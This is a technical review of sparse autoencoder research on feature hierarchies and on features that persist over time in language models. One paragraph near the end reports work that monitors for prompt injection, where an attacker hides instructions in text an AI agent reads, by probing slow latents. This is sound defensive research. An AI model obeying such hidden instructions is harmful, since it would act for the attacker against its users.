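In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask asked what the extra latents in a larger SAE represent. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They called a latent novel if its decoder direction had a similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They then added latents one at a time from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE and recorded whether the reconstruction error fell.

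| Latents in the larger SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel | 628 | 29 |
| 879 similar to an old one | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and concerns words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding a latent that resembles an existing one usually increases the error because the SAE then counts the same information twice.

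Larger dictionaries thus do both. Novel latents make up 43% of the larger SAE in this pair, and Bussmann and Leask give a general figure of about 35%. Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduced the error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs.

They also collected novel latents from SAEs of increasing size into one dictionary and retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, such combined dictionaries use many more latents per token (about 110 at a size of 10,485, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size), so the comparison doesn't show that most of the largest SAE's latents were redundant.

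The 0.7 threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, can also misclassify latents. A comma latent that has fully absorbed punctuation points along p + c. Its similarity to the old punctuation direction is 0.71, so it barely counts as similar. Without absorption, the comma latent points along c and counts as novel, although both SAEs represent commas equally well. The same problem affects curves. If a small SAE covers a flat weekday ring with three directions and a larger one uses seven, with one direction in common, two of the seven count as novel even though the small SAE already covered the ring.

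### Subtypes or pieces of a curve

A reader of the stitching post asked whether the latents that replace a broad one are separate alternatives or corners of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for colour. Capital and lowercase L are separate alternatives, since no letter is halfway between them. "Cold" and "hot" latents divide a continuous range of temperatures, and an SAE could put the boundary almost anywhere.

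Subtypes should rarely be active together and should reappear in another trained SAE, and a larger dictionary should stop splitting them once each has its own latent. Pieces of a curve should overlap at their edges, may have different boundaries in another SAE, and can keep dividing as the dictionary grows. Dalili and Mahdavi's bound ties the number of pieces to the dimension of the feature only in the case of a curve.

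The reader predicted that a single weekday latent would split first into three latents spanning a plane and then into seven. In reply, an author described a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE and separate latents for each day in the 49,152-latent SAE. The larger SAE also had latents that fired on several days, so it did not settle the question. The seven single-day latents are what one would expect from subtypes, but the multi-day latents suggest overlapping pieces of a ring.

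The general weekday latent was close to the mean of the single-day latents. In the cone model of the weekdays, that mean is the axis, which represents what all the days have in common. A broad latent can therefore represent the axis while narrower ones represent positions around it. The same activations can contain both a hierarchy and a ring, and a method that finds the hierarchy may miss the order of the days.

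### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps broad latents active by requiring them to work without the narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full dictionary. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimizes the sum of their errors:

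‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ uses only the latents in prefix i. (A further term revives dead latents.)

Take a dictionary whose first prefix contains only the punctuation latent and whose second adds the comma latent. Suppose each prefix also has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2. The loss on a comma is:

| | Punctuation latent on | Punctuation latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| First prefix | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 2 + 0 = 2.0 |
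| Both latents | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 2.2 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the loss in the second row, which is lower when the broad feature is inactive. The Matryoshka sum also includes the first prefix's loss, which rises by more than the full dictionary's loss falls when the feature is inactive.

The same pressure can distort the general latent. If 40% of punctuation marks are commas, including some of c in the punctuation direction can reduce the first prefix's error. The comma latent can correct for this on commas, but the error remains on other marks. If we ignore the penalty and keep the punctuation latent's value at 1, the total error is lowest when the punctuation direction includes a quarter of c.

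Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial features arranged in a tree, where a feature could occur only if its parent did. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents turned off whenever a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE kept them on and recovered the true directions with only small errors.

A similar contrast appears in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a specific latent for each name and a general one for female words that still fired on both.

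The main benchmarks used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, five prefixes and 500 million tokens of training text. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The small loss in reconstruction is an expected result of reducing absorption. When more latents were active, Gemma predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of other SAEs. Using three prefixes instead of five improved these predictions but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions much worse.

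Bussmann and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions to see how much the latents had in common. It explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's directions but 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's. This suggests that Matryoshka latents are less often combinations of simpler ones, such as a "red triangle" latent that merges colour and shape.

This advantage does not appear in every test. On a model trained to play chess, where researchers know many of the properties that the latents should represent, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the alternatives, and did worse when many latents were active. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2, Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption than TopK SAEs but less absorption for concept families. The SAEs in the GPT-2 tests had three times as many active latents per token as those in the Gemma comparison, so the number of active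 latents may affect the results, as may the choice of prefixes.

### Selecting latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latent values at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. It finds the decoder direction onto which the activation has the largest projection, subtracts that projection, and repeats the search on what remains (the residual). Extra steps never increase the reconstruction error, even when users add them after training.

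The design assumes a hierarchy in which directions from different levels are perpendicular but directions within a level may overlap. For example, the direction for punctuation would be perpendicular to the direction for what is specific to commas, while the directions for different punctuation marks could be similar. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, which encourages the method to choose a next direction that explains something different. The residual is not guaranteed to be perpendicular to earlier directions, but they found that it often nearly was. On artificial hierarchies of this kind, their method preserved the relationships both within and between levels, which the other SAEs they tested, including Matryoshka, did not.

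But sequential selection does not prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains the punctuation direction p and the absorbed comma direction (p + c)/√2. A comma's activation has projections of 1 and 1.41 onto them. The algorithm picks the absorbed direction, which reconstructs the activation fully, so it never selects p. Separate latents for p and c would need two steps to reach the same reconstruction, so a limit on the number of steps favors absorption, much as TopK does.

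*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern consistent with this in GPT-2 small. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions of the four types compared, but did significantly worse than TopK SAEs on both absorption and splitting.

### Explicit parents and children

Neither Matryoshka nor Matching Pursuit SAEs record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for a broad latent that is active nearly every time a narrow one is. Cao and colleagues show that this method can match unrelated latents. One latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another represented expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a politics latent look like its child.

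They therefore also train a probe to detect when the child is active, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with it. In their main test, both must be among the five directions in the dictionary that align best with the probe. Alignment alone is also not enough. For example, a latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with a Monday probe than the time latent did, although these prefixes are not a broader concept than Monday.

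A Tree SAE builds the links in from the start. It arranges latents in levels and gives each one a parent from an earlier level, or no parent. If f is the value that the encoder computes for a latent, its final value is

f if the parent's final value is above zero, and 0 otherwise

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm moves dead children to parents that have accumulated a large error.

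This rule prevents full absorption between a linked parent and child, because turning off the punctuation latent would also turn off the comma latent. But the parent could still fire very weakly, and the first-letter test would not count that as absorption, so the test may make Tree SAEs look better than they are.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and 32 to 80 active, Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both were better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than either. They also contained many more parent–child pairs that met both of Cao and colleagues' conditions, but this is not an independent test, because the training objective and the links are designed to satisfy those conditions. Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other types, and some of their pairs still fail the condition on directions.

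The three designs make different assumptions about hierarchy:

| Design | Assumed hierarchy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Broad latents reduce the error most when the dictionary is small | Broad but rare concepts, and the links between latents |
| Matching Pursuit | Different levels are perpendicular | Broad concepts that overlap with their subtypes, or that a narrower latent has absorbed |
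| Tree SAE | Each latent has at most one parent, which must be active whenever it is | Concepts with two parents, and subtypes that can occur without the general concept |

The restriction to one parent matters because a narrow latent can match several broad ones. Bussmann and colleagues found such cases when they linked latents across SAEs of different sizes, and they kept only the closest match to make the diagram readable. None of the designs represents the order of siblings either. In Tree SAEs, children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence of diversity, but seven latents for the days of the week that divided a ring with little overlap would also give a low figure.

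### Structure at three spatial scales

Researchers can also look for hierarchy in the positions of the decoder directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* reports structure at three spatial scales in Gemma Scope SAEs, but the evidence is much stronger at some scales than at others.

At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms. If one direction changes male to female and another changes commoner to royal, then "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form the corners of a parallelogram. They computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise. They then examined Gemma's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. In layer 0, the main component of the differences was word length, which distorted the parallelograms because paired words can differ greatly in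 length, as "Switzerland" and "Bern" do.

Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, removed much of this distortion and gave clearer parallelograms and trapezoids. But because the method uses the labels, its results need to be compared with results from shuffled labels, as with a fitted circle, and the paper does not report that comparison. The clearer shapes are weak evidence of parallelograms in the activations, and they don't show that the SAE's dictionary contains them.

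At the middle scale are lobes, which group the latents of a layer 12 SAE by how often they fire in the same 256-token stretch of text. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

The controls for the link between lobes and decoder directions are much better. When the researchers shuffled the labels of clusters based on direction, the clusters' agreement with the lobes fell by 954 standard deviations. When they replaced the decoder directions with random ones, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the lobe fell by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With about 16,000 latents, chance agreement varies so little that even a weak relationship would put agreement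 many standard deviations above it.

At the largest scale, the variance of the decoder directions along their principal components falls roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. If the fit were exact, the hundredth component at layer 12 would have 11% of the variance of the first, compared with 33% at layer 0. The control, a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, has a much flatter spectrum. This difference shows only that the dictionary favours some directions, which is not surprising. The spectrum of the model's activations also falls more slowly than the dictionary's, and the researchers leave the reason open.

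The paper also says that the directions are most clustered in the middle layers, but its clustering measure is lowest there. By the paper's definition, a low value means less clustering, so this result is hard to interpret.

Absorption could contribute to both the lobes and the spectrum. If latents for commas and full stops both fully absorb the punctuation direction, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, assuming the directions specific to each mark are perpendicular. If many narrow latents absorbed a direction for code, they would point in similar directions, and the variance along the code direction would increase. Repeating the analysis on an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE for the same layer would show how much of the structure comes from how SAEs divide up features.

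## Features that last for a few tokens or a whole document

The lobes group latents that fire in the same 256-token stretch of text, but they don't show how long each latent stays active within it. A latent for the phrase "all of" is needed for two tokens, while one for cosmology could be useful throughout a paper. An ordinary SAE can contain both, but its training doesn't link the latents that fire on one token to those that fire on the next.

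### Reading one token at a time

Researchers usually shuffle activations from many documents before training an SAE, and the objective simply adds up the loss on each token. As Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time*, minimizing such a loss amounts to finding the most probable latent values under a prior proportional to

exp(−R(z₁)) · exp(−R(z₂)) · exp(−R(z₃)) · …

where zₜ holds the latent values at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. Because the prior is a product, it treats the latent values at different tokens as independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at the start of a document as at the end.

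A latent can stay active across many tokens even under an independent prior. If the language model keeps the topic in its activations, an ordinary SAE can detect it on every token, but the sparsity constraint applies equally each time. A topic latent that is active for 200 tokens incurs the L1 penalty 200 times or, in a TopK SAE, takes one of the k places on all 200 tokens, leaving one fewer for latents that represent the current word.

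Lubana and colleagues found that real activations don't fit this prior. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary between texts, rises steadily with position in the text. A fixed number of active latents should therefore divide manifolds into more pieces later in a document. When they projected each activation onto the space spanned by earlier activations, a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. That figure probably overstates how much the model carries forward, because 500 activations from unrelated text would also cover many of the directions in which activations vary most.

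### Persistence in natural and shuffled documents

A better control is text that stays coherent only within sentences. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, built it by joining intact sentences from different documents. They then measured how long a latent's direction stays prominent after the latent fires. If p(t) is the projection of the activation at token t onto the latent's decoder direction, its persistence at a lag of τ tokens is

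R(τ) = (average of p(t + τ) after the latent fires at t − overall average of p) / (average of p(t) when the latent fires − overall average of p)

For example, if the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 on tokens where the latent fires and 2 ten tokens later, then R(10) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. A value of 1 means that the projection is as large as when the latent fired, and 0 means that it has returned to its average over all tokens.

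Luo and colleagues measured R(τ) at lags of 1 to 512 tokens for ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Median persistence fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents and as τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in shuffled ones. If these fits were exact, persistence at 64 tokens would be 26% of its one-token value in natural text but only 2–3% in shuffled text. Much of the persistence therefore depends on the document staying on one subject.

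But R(τ) doesn't distinguish a feature that the model carries forward from one that new words keep activating. An article about football may have "goal" in one sentence and "penalty" in the next, so a football direction could be prominent 64 tokens later even if the model had carried nothing forward.

A second experiment tested whether earlier latent values help reconstruct the current activation by adding each latent's value from τ tokens earlier, multiplied by a learned weight, to the reconstruction of a fixed SAE. In Pythia, this removed 0.6–0.9% of the reconstruction error at a lag of one token and 0.1–0.2% at 32 tokens. In Gemma, it removed about 0.4% at one token and 0.02% at 16. The effect is very small but real, since latent values from shuffled text didn't help at all. Most of what persists is already in the current activation, where an ordinary SAE can read it. The main problem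 is that an SAE's latents don't show which information is new and which has been there for a while.

### Latents with a memory

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE gives each latent a state that fades over time. At each token, a BatchTopK encoder computes a new value a(t), which is zero for all but about 20 latents. The state h is then

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

where λ is the latent's persistence coefficient. The decoder reads the states instead of the new values, so the reconstruction is x̂ = Dh + b. Training adjusts every λ along with the other weights, using only the reconstruction objective and the usual term for dead latents. If carrying a latent forward reduces the error on later tokens, its λ rises. The formula λ = 0.999·σ(l), where σ squeezes any number l into the range from 0 to 1, keeps λ below 0.999.

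Without new input, a state halves every ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens:

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Share of a new value that enters the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.1% |

A latent that decays slowly also responds slowly. With λ = 0.99, a single new value of 10 raises the state by only 0.1, and a steady input of 10 takes 69 tokens to raise it from 0 to 5. Such a latent suits a topic that many words support but is nearly useless for a single word.

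The Persistent SAEs learned coefficients much lower than the cap. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13. The 95th percentile was about 0.44, which gives a half-life of 0.8 tokens. A Pythia latent for weather and climate, which Luo and colleagues list among their slow examples, has a half-life of 0.7 tokens (λ = 0.38). The slowest example they list for Gemma, a latent for cosmology, has a half-life of 8 tokens (λ = 0.92). Without new input, about 1% of its state would remain after 50 tokens. If these latents follow a subject through a whole document, it is mostly because new input keeps activating them, not because they retain their earlier state.

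The distribution of λ doesn't seem to be an artifact of the training setup. Different starting values gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142, and training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. Latents with a higher λ also had more persistent directions, as measured by R(τ).

Larger models had higher coefficients, with the median rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer contexts. But all the dictionaries had 16,384 latents and about 20 new values per token. A latent that persists doesn't count as a new value, so training favors carrying information forward when new values are scarce, as they probably are for a larger model.

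### Reconstruction and subjects

Persistent SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary ones. In Gemma, a Persistent SAE and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 73% of the variance. But the Persistent SAE has about 560 states above zero per token, compared with about 20 latents in the BatchTopK SAE. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 68.9% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 71.7%. With the 40 largest, the gap was about one percentage point. Most of the extra states are small remainders of earlier values and contribute little.

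To test whether slow latents represent the subject of a text, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token. They defined slow latents as the 1% with the highest λ, or 164 latents. They also took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averaged its latent values over time without retraining the encoder. The table gives the results for Gemma:

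| | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of latents | AUC with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.52 (random 1%) | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged with λ = 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 (random 1%) | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK averaged with a learned λ for each latent | 73% | 0.55 (slowest 1%) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 (slowest 1%) | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few latents without using any subject labels, and this seems to require learning the encoder and the coefficients together. But the highest score in the table comes from averaging an ordinary SAE's latents over time, although that ruins the reconstruction. Any average over time helps the probe because neighbouring tokens nearly always have the same subject.

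Averaging also explains why slow states look smooth. Gemma's slow states scored 0.03 on the researchers' measure of the largest jumps between tokens, while the new values that are averaged to produce them scored 0.26, rougher than ordinary SAE latents. Smoothness is therefore not independent evidence that the SAE has found slow features.

Luo and colleagues also used slow latents to monitor for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma read records of another model attempting tasks, including some in which the attack had failed. At the end of the injected text, probes on the new values and on ordinary latents were 94–97% accurate. Their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while probes on the slow states remained informative. Steering Gemma along the slow probe's direction made it more likely to flag the record, but the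 experiment doesn't show that steering would affect the agent that produced the record. The slow latents may have been responding to how the agent dealt with the injection, since their half-lives of a few tokens were probably too short to retain information about the injection itself.

### Choosing the slow latents in advance

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features before training. They train this group like the first of two prefixes in a Matryoshka SAE. Their addition is a contrastive loss, which compares the group's latent values zₜ with those on the previous token. For each text in a training batch, the loss includes

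−log( exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σ exp s(zₜ, z′ₜ₋₁) )

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all the texts in the batch, including its own. (A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction.) The loss is low if the high-level latents stay similar from one token to the next but differ between texts.

The comparison with other texts prevents a trivial solution in which the latents are the same for every token. With two texts, if a token's latents have a similarity of 0.9 to those of the previous token in its own text and 0.1 to those of the previous token in the other text, the loss is 0.37. If the latents were the same for every token, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on changes between tokens, the latents became 7 points worse for identifying a question's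 subject and 10 points worse for identifying which question a token came from.

Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Their latents identified subjects and individual questions better than those of the other SAEs, and parts of speech about as well. Steering with high-level latents also gave a better balance between changing the model's text and keeping it coherent. However, the test on individual questions is close to the training objective, because the loss directly rewards similar latents on neighbouring tokens of the same text.

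The contrastive loss seems to shift slow and fast behaviour between groups of latents more than it makes the dictionary slower overall. On Gemma, the high-level group was smoother than a Matryoshka SAE's first group (0.10 compared with 0.15, where lower is smoother), but the remaining latents were rougher than the Matryoshka SAE's (0.15 compared with 0.12). Over the whole dictionary, the score was 0.13 with the contrastive loss and 0.14 for the Matryoshka SAE.

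Design choices also affect which features end up in the slow group. In Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour improved the identification of questions by 11 points but worsened that of parts of speech by 10. Enlarging the high-level group to half the dictionary had a similar effect. A Persistent SAE does not fix a slow group before training, but users must still decide which values of λ count as slow.

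### What the context predicts and what is new

Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation instead of the dictionary:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

The predictable code pₜ comes from an attention layer that combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from what is left. Training minimizes the reconstruction error with a limit or penalty on the novel code only, so the predictable code can use many latents at once. Only the novel code has to be independent over time. The current activation helps determine which earlier tokens the attention layer combines, so the predictable code isn't quite a forecast.

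To check that the division separates slow from fast information, they split the model's activations into slow and fast waves with equal energy. They then measured each code's similarity to the two parts using CKA, which compares which tokens two representations treat as alike. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35–0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, so they miss less of the slow part than the novel code does.

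The predictable code grouped the tokens of stories by event and separated the user's text from the assistant's in conversations. It also recovered the layout of a graph that the model could learn only from its prompt. Replacing the graph position in the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine positions. Replacing it in the other codes gave no such control.

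Some of these tests favour any code that averages over context. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb, but a reader first takes it for a noun. The predictable code gave similar results for such sentences and for unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the code reflects the correct reading, but a code that depended little on the current word might give the same result. Averaged SAE latents would be a useful baseline, because averaging alone helped a lot in Luo and colleagues' subject test.

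The predictable code makes up 74–80% of the length of the reconstruction but explains only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel code explains 64–66%. Some of the predictable code may be close to a constant, because a large component that hardly changes adds length without explaining variance.

Luo and colleagues compared the three methods using dictionaries of the same width and 500 million training tokens:

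| | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Trainable parameters, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 94% | 73% | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE | 93% | 70% | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91% | 62% | 1,112 million |
| Persistent SAE | 93% | 73% | 76 million |

The difference in size is clear, because the attention layer alone has about 1.07 billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE adds only 16,384 coefficients. The accuracy figures are less certain because they come from the developers of one of the competing methods. Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion tokens and found that their method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as BatchTopK. They also say they did little tuning and training was sometimes unstable, so better settings might close the gap.

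### Slow is not periodic

A slow latent changes little from one token to the next. A latent that is periodic over token positions rises and falls at a fixed interval, such as every three tokens or every three hundred. The latents for years ending in 7 are instead periodic along the number line, and may fire only once in a document.

A Persistent SAE's memory cannot create a rhythm, because after a single burst the state shrinks by the same factor at each token. When the input is rhythmic, the memory weakens fast waves more than slow ones. With λ = 0.9, a wave with a period of 100 tokens keeps 86% of its amplitude, and one with a period of 10 tokens keeps 17%. To produce a rhythm without rhythmic input, at least two latents would have to influence each other's states, but in this design each latent carries forward only its own state.

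Researchers could detect a rhythm from R(τ) if they measured it at every lag. For a slow latent, R(τ) declines towards zero. For a latent that fires at the peaks of a 20-token wave, it falls to −1 at a lag of 10 and returns to 1 at lags of 20, 40 and 60. Luo and colleagues used lags of 1, 4, 16, 32 and further powers of two. At the first four, R(τ) for this wave would be 0.95, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. This pattern would look irregular for one latent and disappear in the median over many latents with different periods.

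Regular firing can also come from the layout of the text. Bhalla and colleagues noticed "periodic behavior" in the latents of a Temporal SAE on a biology question, with a peak at each multiple-choice option. A few options of similar length are enough to produce this pattern, and one much longer option would make the intervals uneven. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for the number of characters since the last line break, which would similarly fire once per line in text of constant width.

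Evidence that a latent follows a true rhythm over token positions would have to rule out other explanations. A peak in the latent's Fourier spectrum should stand out from the spectrum of a slow random signal, which has more power at long periods. Compared with a flat spectrum, almost any slow latent would look periodic. The intervals between firings should also be nearly equal. If a latent fired at random once every 20 tokens on average, the standard deviation of the intervals would be about 20 tokens, but a rhythm would make it much smaller. Finally, the interval should be the same in prose, code and dialogue.

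Inserting words would be a more direct test. If seven tokens were added before the second option of the biology question, a latent that responds to the options would reach its later peaks seven tokens further on, while one that follows token position would peak at the same positions as before. GPT-2 could support a latent that follows position, because its position vectors form a helix. A latent whose activation depended on one coordinate around the helix would rise and fall with position in any text.
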